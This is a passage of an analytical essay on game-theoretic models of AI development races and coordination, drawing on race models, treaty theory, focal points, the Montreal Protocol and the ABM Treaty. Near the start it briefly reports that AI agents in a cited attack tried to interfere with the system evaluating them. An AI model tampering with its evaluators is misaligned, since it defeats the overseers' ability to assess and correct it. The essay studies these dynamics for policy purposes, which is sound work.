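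Musk's suggestion that companies continue their research but withhold the results would probably lengthen the lag. In the model, a hidden capability creates no danger until its release, so the model may understate the risk of his proposal. An AI system can evidently do damage while its developer is still testing it. According to Outlook India, the agents in the attack on Hugging Face that Amodei cited also tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

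Faster news never makes pacing harder to sustain in this model and can make it easier, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it could destroy a joint stop. A firm that quickly learns its rival has sped up can speed up too, and the prospect of this discourages cheating. But if a firm can learn only that its rival has stopped, quick news gives it a reason to wait before stopping itself. An inspection system that promptly reports violations is therefore safer than one that only confirms compliance, at least when firms can retaliate.

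### What the models assume about the danger

In both papers, each firm knows the hazard and knows that its rival uses the same figures. Fudenberg and Koh assume this shared knowledge and don't explain how firms could acquire it, so their results can't establish that firms must agree about the danger. But readers can use their equations to work out which disagreements would matter.

As in the RAND model, differing estimates of the hazard may be harmless. In *Racing to Ruin*, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and instant monitoring, two laboratories that estimate a constant hazard at 0.6 and 3 should both stop immediately, as long as each knows that the other's estimate is above 0.5. A laboratory that estimates it at 0.4 would behave exactly like a hostile type, even if it meant well.

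A disagreement about whether stopping removes the danger could do more harm. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which the hazard remains after both firms have stopped, as it might if existing systems could still cause a catastrophe. A firm then gains no safety by stopping except by avoiding further increases in the hazard. It stops only when

$$\alpha \leq \frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda'$ is the rate at which further development raises the hazard. If the hazard is high but constant, $\lambda'$ is zero and the firm never stops. Two laboratories could both put the hazard at 1 and still act in opposite ways, because one thinks that stopping would end the danger and the other thinks it is too late for that. A higher constant hazard wouldn't change the second laboratory's mind.

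In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on how developers build and test their systems, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He is questioning a more basic assumption of the models in both papers, that a given capability, or a given lead over safety, carries the same hazard whoever develops it. If Amodei is right, a firm may think that its own development is safe and its rival's is dangerous, which would give it less reason to stop and more reason to stay ahead.

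The restriction to two firms also matters. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up, which would make two firms a fair approximation. Amodei, however, writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. Fudenberg and Koh point out that with instant monitoring and complete trust, the argument for stopping extends to any number of firms, but they work out the zones of trust only for two. As a rough guide, suppose a firm has three rivals, a single hostile one is enough to sustain the danger, and the payoffs otherwise match the original example with a one-year delay. The firm would need 11% confidence that all three were rational, or about 48% confidence in each if their types were independent.

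Disagreement about the danger makes that confidence harder to reach, because even a rational rival won't stop if it thinks the hazard is too low. If Alder is 90% sure that Birch is rational, but sees only a 10% chance that a rational Birch would put the hazard above 0.5, its confidence in Birch is 9%. In the original example with a one-year delay, that is too low for either way of stopping. Further assurances of Birch's good faith could raise Alder's confidence to 10% at most. Evidence of the danger could raise it to 90% if it convinced Birch and Alder knew that it had.

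## When better information makes restraint harder

Accurate information can't leave an actor deciding alone worse off, because the actor can always ignore it. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) explains why this stops being true when several actors respond to the same news. Alder can ignore a report but can't make Birch ignore it, and Birch's reaction may leave both worse off. Evidence that convinces Birch of the danger may help the two laboratories trust each other, but news of each other's research progress can make both more reckless.

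### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up, rather than making a single choice between restraint and racing.

1. Each team has a capability $x$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
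3. A team's score is $x-s$, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability $s$. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works. The number $e$ measures the enmity between the teams. When $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

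The safety that two teams choose in equilibrium depends on what they know:

- If neither knows even its own capability, both choose $\mu/2e$, or complete safety if that is more than 1.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses $x/(1+e)$, again up to 1.
- If each knows both capabilities, the leader chooses $\Delta/e$, up to 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead.

The last rule follows from the other team's choice between overtaking the leader and staying behind. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety below $s-\Delta$, so its payoff from winning is at most $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s$. It therefore stays behind as long as $(1-e)s \geq s-\Delta$, or $s \leq \Delta/e$. The leader takes as many precautions as it can within that limit, which means almost none when its lead is tiny.

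Suppose $\mu$ is 3, $e$ is 1, and the two teams are Alder and Birch. The chances of disaster for two possible pairs of capabilities are as follows.

| Alder's capability | Birch's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.2 | 0% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 25% | 0% |

Learning how strong a rival is can make a laboratory more or less careful. In the first row, each laboratory knows that it is strong and takes full precautions until it learns that the other is just as strong. In the second row, Alder cuts corners because it fears that Birch is stronger, and stops when it learns that Birch is far behind.

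Averaging over every possible pair shows which effect is larger. If $\mu$ is at least $1+e$, the overall chance of disaster with two teams is

$$\frac{(1+e)^2}{3\mu^2}\;\text{ if each knows only its own capability, and }\;\frac{e(3\mu-e)}{3\mu^2}\;\text{ if each knows both.}$$

With $\mu=3$ and $e=1$, these are 4/27 and 8/27, or about 15% and 30%, so learning the rival's capability doubles the risk. If neither team knew its own capability, the risk would be zero. Each team would have an even chance of winning, so giving up one percentage point of safety would lower its payoff by half a point, and the resulting better chance of winning would raise it by only a third of a point.

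Lower enmity can reverse the order of the last two columns.

| Enmity ($e$) | Range of capability ($\mu$) | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, capability varies so little that a team always cuts corners if it knows only its own score. If it knows both teams' scores, it can cut fewer corners when it has a clear lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams share more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it private otherwise.

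The risk also depends on the number of teams. With $\mu$ at 5 and $e$ at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22% if everybody knows everything. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% to about 1%, because a team weak enough to gamble is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

### How much a small lead counts

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

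$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}.$$

Emery-Xu and colleagues call $m$ the decisiveness of the race. When $m$ is 0, every competitor is equally likely to win, and as it grows, the outcome approaches that of the earlier model. They expect low decisiveness early in the development of a new technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness near the end.

When enmity is 1, two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety of $2/m$, or complete safety if $m$ is 2 or less. The next table, calculated from the model, compares them with two states whose capabilities differ by one unit. In both columns, each state knows both capabilities.

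| Decisiveness ($m$) | Chance of disaster if evenly matched | Chance of disaster if one unit apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |

When luck matters a lot, evenly matched states have little to gain by cutting corners. As small leads become decisive, the danger rises steeply if the states are evenly matched, but much less if one is well ahead.

This is why decisiveness determines whether states should know each other's capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with a capability range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when decisiveness ($m$) is below 6, and less dangerous when it is above 6. When capabilities are private, most of the risk comes from weak states that cut corners because they expect to be behind. These states don't become much more careful as decisiveness falls, whereas rivals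 that know they are close do. Above 6, the difference can be small. If the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put both risks at about 49% with these settings.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, two of which involve the same rivals in the same years. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that accurate public information might have prevented this buildup. They treat the space race as the opposite case, because the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that its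 rival was slightly ahead and hurried to launch its own satellite four months later.

The missile case only partly supports their account. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning it was ahead by ten to one, so fear of being behind can't explain why it kept building. A wide gap also may not always reduce the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

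The model also assumes that both states know how decisive the race is. If Alder thinks Birch believes a small lead will be decisive, Alder may cut corners to keep up, even if it doesn't share that belief. Exaggerated claims of rapid progress could cause this without changing either laboratory's real capability.

### Capability and intention

Both models are about what actors know of each other's capabilities, not their intentions. Alder and Birch each already know how much the other wants to win and correctly predict how much safety the other would choose at any level of capability. Neither has a conditional plan to reveal, such as stopping if the other stops. The results therefore don't show that it would be harmful for Alder to learn that Birch prefers joint restraint.

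Inspections can make restraint harder, because an inspector who confirms that a laboratory has paused may also discover how far its research has got. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, revealing hidden progress helped firms to pace themselves, since a firm that saw its rival speed up could retaliate. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they cannot retaliate, and disclosure can only change how tempted they are to cut safety. An inspector who reported only whether a laboratory had kept to an agreed safety standard would provide assurance without telling close rivals how close they are.

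Keeping everything secret isn't a good answer either. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and so to agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium. A known gap between a leader and a laggard can even be the basis of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

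### The veil of uncertainty

Treaty theorists have found another kind of ignorance that can help. In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young (1989) asked why states set up joint arrangements for some cross-border problems but not others. In later work cited by Kolstad and Ulph, he argued that states can agree more easily before they know which of them will win and lose. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this ignorance the veil of uncertainty.

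Suppose two countries consider a treaty that takes effect only if both sign. Complying would lower each country's payoff by 3, while the treaty's benefits would raise one country's payoff by 8 and the other's by 1. Nobody knows which country would get the larger benefit, and each is equally likely to.

| | First country's net gain | Second country's net gain | Does the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
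| Before they know | 1.5 on average | 1.5 on average | Yes |
| After a study shows that the first benefits more | 5 | −2 | No |

Before the study, each country expects an average benefit of 4.5, so both sign. Afterwards the second country refuses and both get nothing, although the treaty's total benefit hasn't changed. The first country could still persuade the second to sign by paying it 3, which would leave the first with a gain of 2 and the second with a gain of 1.

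Uncertainty about who would be harmed helps only if the treaty still binds countries once they find out. If the second country could withdraw as soon as it read the study, an early signature would achieve little. Countries also have to be uncertain enough when they sign, and a low-lying island doesn't need a study to know that it would suffer from rising seas.

If the countries are uncertain about the size of the benefit but not about who gets it, information has the opposite effect in this example. Suppose both will receive the same benefit, which is equally likely to be 2 or 7. If they sign without knowing, each gains 1.5 on average. If they learn first, they sign only when the benefit is 7, and each gains 2 on average. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, calls uncertainty that all countries share "systematic" and uncertainty about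 who wins or loses "distributional".

In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) applied the idea to three countries, each of which can stay out of an agreement and still benefit from the others' efforts. They concluded that similar countries form coalitions more easily, that talks should therefore start early, and that better science might do more harm than good.

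The version of the model in Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (the two papers share a main title) can be worked out in full. Each of three countries chooses how much to cut its pollution. A cut of $y$ costs the country $y^2/2$, and each unit cut by any country benefits the three countries by 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while an outsider chooses the cut that is best for itself.

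If nobody knows which country has which benefit, each expects a benefit of 2. All three can sign, each cuts 6 units, and their payoffs add up to 54. If they learn their benefits first, they face these choices.

| Benefit per unit | Payoff if all three sign | Payoff if this country alone stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |

The country that benefits least would pay for large cuts and gain nothing overall, so it leaves. No treaty between the other two is stable either, and once everyone acts alone, the total falls from 54 to 29. Payments between countries solve the problem here too, because the treaty produces 54 and the three need only 51 between them to match what each would get by staying out.

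Finus and Pintassilgo's results for larger groups make the veil look less important. With four or more countries and no payments between them, three sign under the veil and two sign without it, so neither treaty covers many countries. If there are at least ten countries and they can compensate each other, they do better by learning first. Their differences then become useful, because a country with a strong interest in cuts can pay another that is able to make them. Fujita also extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

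### Learning before or after signing

In contrast to Young, Richard Cooper suggested in 1989 that countries will agree to solve a common problem only after they have resolved most of the uncertainty. Kolstad and Ulph examined this disagreement using a model in which the damage from pollution may turn out to be high or low but is the same for every country, so learning doesn't create winners and losers.

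In an example with ten countries, each country gains 1 by polluting, and each polluter lowers every country's payoff, including its own, by $\gamma$. Treaty members stop polluting if their number multiplied by $\gamma$ is at least 1. A member stays only if its departure would make the others start polluting again, so a stable treaty has just enough members to make stopping worthwhile. That means two members if $\gamma$ is 0.6 and nine if it is 0.12.

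Suppose the two values are equally likely, so their average is 0.36. Without a treaty, all ten countries pollute and their combined loss averages 26.

| When countries learn the damage | Members if damage is low | Members if damage is high | Average combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 3 | 18.2 |
| Before signing | 9 | 2 | 20.1 |
| After signing, before deciding whether to pollute | 2 | 2 | 21.0 |

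The number of countries that sign a treaty is a poor measure of what it achieves. Learning before signing raises average membership from 3 to 5.5, yet the countries lose more. When the damage is low, nine countries sign, but the treaty only cuts their combined loss from 2 to 0.2. When the damage is high, two members find it worthwhile to stop by themselves, the other eight rely on them and don't stop, and the loss falls only from 50 to 40.

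If countries sign first and learn later, a treaty with nine members would do far better than any in the table, because its members would stop polluting whether the damage was low or high. But each member would be tempted to leave, because if the damage turned out to be high, the other eight would stop polluting without it. With these numbers, the treaty holds only if the countries think the chance of low damage is at least 83%. Kolstad and Ulph find more generally that the small treaty is always stable, while the large one is stable only if low damage is likely enough. They conclude that learning generally reduces total welfare, whether it happens before or after signing.

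Finus and Pintassilgo reach the opposite conclusion when all countries share the same uncertainty. In their model, a stable treaty has three members however severe the damage, so better information only helps the countries choose the right cuts. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, better information also changes how many countries sign. Economists have no general rule for whether learning the severity of a shared danger will help a treaty, and the answer can depend on how a model represents free riding.

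### What the uncertainty is about

Considering each kind of uncertainty separately resolves most of the apparent conflict between these results and the chip game, in which uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation.

| What actors are unsure of | Usual effect of finding out | When the effect differs |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Makes agreement harder, because those with little at stake refuse | Payments from those with more at stake can restore the agreement |
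| Where the threshold lies | Makes restraint easier if the range becomes narrow enough | A slightly narrower range may change nothing |
| Who is ahead | Raises the risk if rivals are close and small leads are decisive | Lowers the risk if luck matters more, or if one moderate rival is far behind |
| What the other will do | Makes restraint easier if the other turns out to be willing | Makes it harder if the other is hostile, or if quick news encourages each side to wait for the other |

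The players in the chip game still had identical interests after they learned the threshold. In the treaty examples, two countries had the same interests before the study, but because of it one wanted the treaty and the other didn't. Similarity helped the countries agree. In a technology race it can make agreement harder, since only one side can win and evenly matched rivals may have the most to gain from a little extra risk.

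One piece of research can reduce two kinds of uncertainty, with opposite effects. Suppose all ten players in the chip game know that the threshold is 150 chips. Only five will suffer the €15 loss if the group falls short, and nobody knows which five. Each player faces an average loss of €7.50, which is more than the €5.25 net cost of a share, so everyone buying a share is still an equilibrium. However, a player must now be 70% confident that the others will buy theirs, up from 35%.

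If a study then names the five at risk, the other five stop buying chips. The five at risk can buy only 100 between them, so the catastrophe is certain even though everyone knows how to prevent it. Those at risk could still save themselves by paying the others to take part. Covering a second share would raise each one's cost to €10.50, less than the €15 they would lose. But they would have to negotiate that payment with people who now know they are safe. An agreement to compensate whoever turned out to have little at stake would be easier to reach before the study than after.

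## Joint action without a shared model

Countries behind a veil of uncertainty can sign a treaty because none of them yet knows enough to object. Actors who already disagree about the danger, or suspect each other's motives, need another basis for acting together. There are several, and each works without at least one premise of the claim, though most rely on something else the actors have in common.

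### Meeting without a plan

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) set puzzles for people who had to coordinate with a partner they couldn't talk to. In one, two parachutists land in different places with the same map and must find each other to be rescued. On one version of the map, seven of the eight people he asked chose the bridge. In other puzzles, partners won a prize if they gave the same answer. The table's last two columns are calculated from his counts.

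| Puzzle | Most common answer | Chance that two respondents match | Chance if both choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads (36 of 42) | 75% | 50% |
| Tick one of 16 squares | Upper left (24 of 41) | At least 34% | 6% |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 each (36 of 41) | At least 77% | About 1%, in whole dollars |

Schelling admitted his sample was unscientific, but luck can't explain results like these. He called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose it. Being unique helps an option stand out. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

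Focal points don't depend on the third premise. People can use them without an explicit model of their partner, though they do need a similar background. When Schelling asked people where in New York they would meet a stranger, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Many of them were Yale students, he told the Richmond Fed in an interview. Most male students in New England then attended men's colleges, and couples from different colleges often met in New York. Visitors from another country might have chosen the Empire State Building.

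Schelling thought that enemies find limits in war in a similar way. The main powers in Europe didn't use poison gas against each other's troops in the Second World War. A treaty had banned it in 1925, but he considered their agreement largely tacit. "Some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" needed no explanation. He concluded that a tacit limit must differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. By this reasoning, rivals who can't negotiate would find it easier to keep to a complete pause than to a one-third slowdown. Fear of retaliation also discouraged the use of gas, but it could have supported many limits, so it doesn't explain why the limit was zero.

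An actor can create a focal point just by speaking first. In one puzzle, a player proposes the letter R, and the organiser stops the conversation before the partner can reply. Eight of the nine people in the partner's position chose R, although they had never agreed to it. A laboratory could name a date for a pause, and a rival could adopt the date without answering. However, Schelling noted that a government may not want to discuss limits on a war at all, because its enemy will take fewer risks if the war might be unlimited.

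### When one partner prefers another answer

Schelling also tried puzzles in which the partners wanted different things. In one, both won money if they matched, with one partner getting $3 for heads and $2 for tails, and the other the reverse. Sixteen of the 22 people offered more for heads chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 offered more for tails. Random pairs of these players would match 58% of the time, compared with 75% in the version with equal prizes. Schelling was impressed that so many people accepted the smaller prize.

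Later experimenters found that focal points are more fragile than Schelling thought. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine that they and a partner each had to choose one of two Chicago skyscrapers. When the payoffs were equal, 90% of 60 people chose the famous Sears Tower, which implies that partners would match 82% of the time. When one partner would earn very slightly more at one building and the other partner at the other, only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. Partners would then match about 52% of the time, barely more often than by tossing coins.

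The high stakes of a catastrophe may not make actors overlook such small differences. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes improved coordination only when the partners' payoffs were equal. This is weak evidence about governments, because no laboratory can offer stakes like those of a real catastrophe, but it does not support the hope that danger alone will make them agree on terms.

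Hiding the conflict doesn't reliably help either. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), pairs of players claimed discs on a grid, and neither player earned anything if both claimed the same disc. One disc could lie closer to each player, which suggested an obvious division. Players who knew only their own payoffs, and so couldn't be sure that their interests conflicted, coordinated if anything less well than players who knew they were in conflict, although Isoni and colleagues had expected them to use this clue more. When nobody knew the exact payoffs, the clue helped more, though still less than when there was no conflict. Players who can't negotiate evidently still consider what they know about their own gains.

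An even compromise can serve as a focal point. Isoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two of the three options paid one partner 10 and the other 9. When the third option paid both partners 9, 69% of players chose it, but only 5.6% did when it paid them 9 and 8.

Too many prominent options can also prevent coordination. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes an experiment that offered students $5 for matching a partner's choice. When the options were two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose the city. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose the city, and partners matched no more often than by chance. Yet 92% of another group picked Shanghai when asked which option differed from the others. A dozen well-known proposals for a pause could similarly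 make it harder for rivals to settle on one.

In the running example, both laboratories prefer joint restraint to a race, so their interests are more likely to conflict over the terms, such as who stops first or what counts as stopping. A mismatch also does more harm to the laboratory that holds back. If Alder thought Birch was as likely to follow a signal as the players with equal payoffs in the skyscraper game, it would be 90% confident, well above the two thirds it needs. If it judged by the players with unequal payoffs instead, it would be only 60% confident and would race. Both figures are probably too high for real laboratories, because neither skyscraper was a safe choice in the way that racing is.

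### One rule, several reasons

Actors who can talk may be able to agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Judges do this routinely, because they must decide cases together while disagreeing about what justice requires. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) calls the results "incompletely theorized agreements", because the judges accept an outcome and a modest explanation for it but not a common theory behind it. Similarly, one person may support a law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, another because they want stable ecosystems, and a third because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

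Sunstein quotes Justice Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice. Breyer said the commission couldn't work out a rational scale of punishments because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He suggested that anyone who doubted this should rank every crime by how much punishment it deserves and compare the list with those of friends.

This kind of agreement avoids the fourth premise, that the actors' models must match, but it has to be about something concrete. Legislators often agree only on a principle, for example that regulation must be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and let an agency decide what the words mean. Rival laboratories have no such agency, so if each had promised only to leave a margin of safety, each could sincerely believe that it was keeping its promise and the other was cheating. In *Incompletely Theorized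 Agreements* (1995), Sunstein observes that participants in legal disputes who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. For the laboratories, that might be a list of required tests or a limit on the computing power used to train a system.

AI policy researchers Stix and Maas have proposed using such agreements to unite people who worry about AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, with those who worry about far more powerful future systems. Both groups might support restrictions on surveillance, one to protect citizens now and the other to prevent a future regime from imposing its values permanently. They might also support caution in publishing research that criminals could misuse. Stix and Maas recommend these agreements as a stopgap when a practical problem is urgent and a disagreement can't be resolved soon. They warn that a carelessly worded agreement could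 become another statement of vague principles.

Their proposal is about allies who want to persuade a government. If one group supports a surveillance law and the other doesn't, the first loses some influence, but it doesn't fall behind in a dangerous race. Judges are similarly safe because courts can enforce their decisions. An agreement between rivals lacks that protection, so the reasons behind it can matter.

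Suppose Alder would get 5 from racing alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but expects lawsuits to reduce this to 3. Birch holds back because it fears a catastrophe, and assumes that Alder does so for the same reason. Each is 80% sure that the other will hold back, and both keep to a pause. Then a court rules that AI developers aren't liable for the harm their systems cause. Alder's payoff from racing alone returns to 5, so it races whatever it expects Birch to do. Birch sees the ruling but doesn't realize that it affects Alder's choice, so it holds back alone. Stix and Maas warn that the parties to an agreement like this may not know under what conditions it will break down. Birch needed to know that Alder's restraint depended on the threat of lawsuits, even though it didn't need to share Alder's view of the danger.

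### Making restraint pay

A treaty can change the payoffs so that countries gain by holding back even if they care little about the danger. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to cut their production and consumption of CFCs and stop importing them from countries outside the treaty. Later they also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs. A country outside the treaty could be exempted from these restrictions by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

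The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. A country that ratified early therefore didn't have to make cuts while its main competitors did nothing.

The two provisions remove different obstacles, as the payoffs of the running example illustrate. Assume that racing alone would pay 5 without a treaty.

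| Arrangement | Payoff from racing alone | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 5 | No level is enough |
| Trade restrictions that take 2 from a lone racer | 3 | 67% |
| Trade restrictions that take 4 from a lone racer | 1 | 40% |

Trade restrictions turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but a country that holds back alone still gets nothing. The threshold removes this risk from signing. If a treaty binds two countries only when both have signed, a country that signs gets 4 if the other signs and 2 if it doesn't, while a country that refuses gets 2 either way. Signing can't make a country worse off, so it can sign without being confident that the other will. After the treaty takes effect, each country still has to trust the other to comply, which is why members of the Montreal Protocol also report their production and trade every year.

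If every racer faced a penalty of more than 2, even when both raced, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other did. That would eliminate the first two premises. But somebody must impose the penalty, and countries that are all racing have no reason to punish one another with trade restrictions. These restrictions become effective only once enough countries have joined, after which each new member leaves outsiders with fewer countries to trade with.

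Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were responsible for the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The United States wanted much deeper cuts than the European Community did, but every country eventually joined.

Nobody can tell how much of this success was due to the trade restrictions. American officials estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, so the largest consumer may never have been in a stag hunt. A few large chemical companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes. Some scholars have also emphasised the influence of experts. The winter 1992 issue of International Organization, on how communities of experts shape international policy, included an article on the CFC ban. Still, governments that disagreed about how far to cut accepted the same limits, and the treaty gave even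 indifferent countries a reason to join.

### Agreeing on how to form beliefs

Clifton, whose software agents collided because they saw slightly different payoffs, has also studied agents that disagree about the odds. He imagines developers who each release an AI system to act for them. One system threatens another and may or may not have committed to carrying out the threat. If the two systems lack a common prior, meaning they judge the odds differently from the start, they can reach an outcome that both wanted to avoid.

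Suppose the target would lose 30 by giving in to a threat and 100 if the threat were carried out. It will then give in if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the threatening system is committed. The threatening system puts that chance at 40%, assumes the target does too, and commits itself. But the target puts the chance at 20% and refuses, so the threatening system carries out the threat. A common prior of either 40% or 20% would have prevented this disaster. At 40%, the target would have given in to the extortion, and at 20%, the threatening system would have expected a refusal and made no threat.

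The systems could report their estimates and average them, as Clifton proposed for payoffs, but the target would gain by reporting a low figure. He suggests instead that the developers agree in advance on a formula $L$ that measures how badly an estimate fits the evidence. Each system would then use the estimate with the lowest score on the data $H$ that both have seen:

$$p(H)=\arg\min_p L(p,H).$$

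The developers can choose the formula without agreeing about the danger or even discussing it, but the systems do end up with matching beliefs. The proposal therefore still depends on the fourth premise but makes it easier to satisfy. It also requires that both systems have the same data and that each developer can check that the other's system uses the formula.

Even then, two systems may have different ideas of a fair result. In one of Clifton's examples, two players repeatedly play a lopsided game of Chicken. They could take turns giving way, or one could give way 12 times for every 7 times the other does, which would make their average payoffs roughly equal. Both arrangements are reasonable, but a system that follows one will clash with a system that follows the other.

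If developers can agree on all of this, they might as well build one system together. Clifton answers that they may be able to agree on only some of it, and could then reserve the common method for the most dangerous encounters.

The method would be harder for governments to use than for software, because officials can't choose what to believe. Suppose two governments agree to act as if a race had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, which each counts as a loss of 20. By the earlier formula, each should then hold back if it is at least 40% sure that the other will. But if one government privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, its own threshold is 50%. If it is 45% sure that the other will hold back, the agreement tells it to hold back too, while its own estimate favours racing. Agreeing on an estimate can settle an honest disagreement about method, but it can't make a government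 act against what it thinks are its interests.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union offers some of the best evidence that rivals need a shared model. In the 1960s, both countries were developing missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Many American strategists had concluded that these defences were dangerous. A country with partial defences might strike first, hoping to stop the weakened retaliation, and its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm them. On this theory, each side was safer if both remained vulnerable.

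The Soviet leadership at first rejected the idea. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put the argument to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. In May 1972, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors per site, far too few to protect a whole country. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each.

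*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) attributes this change largely to a community of American experts. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to draw on and depended on abstract theories. The experts developed a theory of arms control, which the American government adopted as the basis for negotiations. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings between American and Soviet scientists, and the treaty put them into practice.

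If Adler is right, the two governments could cooperate because they had come to understand the danger in a similar way. His account also explains why they saw limits on defence as a form of safety, which a simple wish to save money doesn't explain. A government that thought its rival's defences were harmless would have had little reason to bargain over them.

### Money and satellites

A rival explanation is that either side might have welcomed an excuse to stop building missile defences, whatever it believed about stability. The Soviet Union then needn't have changed its mind about strategy. Interceptors were expensive and unreliable, and an attacker could defeat them more cheaply by adding warheads. Suppose, for illustration, that each warhead costs 1 and the interceptors needed to stop it cost 3. If a country spends 30 on defence, its rival can cancel that protection by spending another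 10 on warheads.

The Soviet Union also had reason to fear falling behind. The United States decided in 1967 to deploy a system of its own, and its technology was generally more advanced. A treaty would restrain the United States before it could exploit its lead.

Satellites made such a treaty practical. Missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build, and both countries could photograph them from space. The treaty relied on these "national technical means" of verification, and forbade both sides from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding sites from them. Each government could see what the other had built, so it did not have to know what the other thought about nuclear war. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

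Soviet conduct after 1972 fits the rival explanation at least as well as Adler's. The Soviet Union kept the missile defences around Moscow and continued to invest heavily in air defence and shelters. Its leaders would have had less reason to do this if they had fully accepted that vulnerability made them safer. They may have accepted a narrower idea, that an unlimited race in missile defences would leave both sides poorer and no safer.

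The two explanations are compatible. A government can use satellites to check that its rival has stopped building radars, and high costs give it a reason to stop building its own, but neither explains why it would want to trade its own restraint for its rival's. American experts may have supplied the idea of that bargain, while high costs made it attractive and satellites allowed each side to check that the other was complying. Even on that reading, the case shows only that a shared theory can help rivals cooperate. To show that they need one, Adler would have to rule out a treaty based on costs and satellites alone, which a single case can't do.

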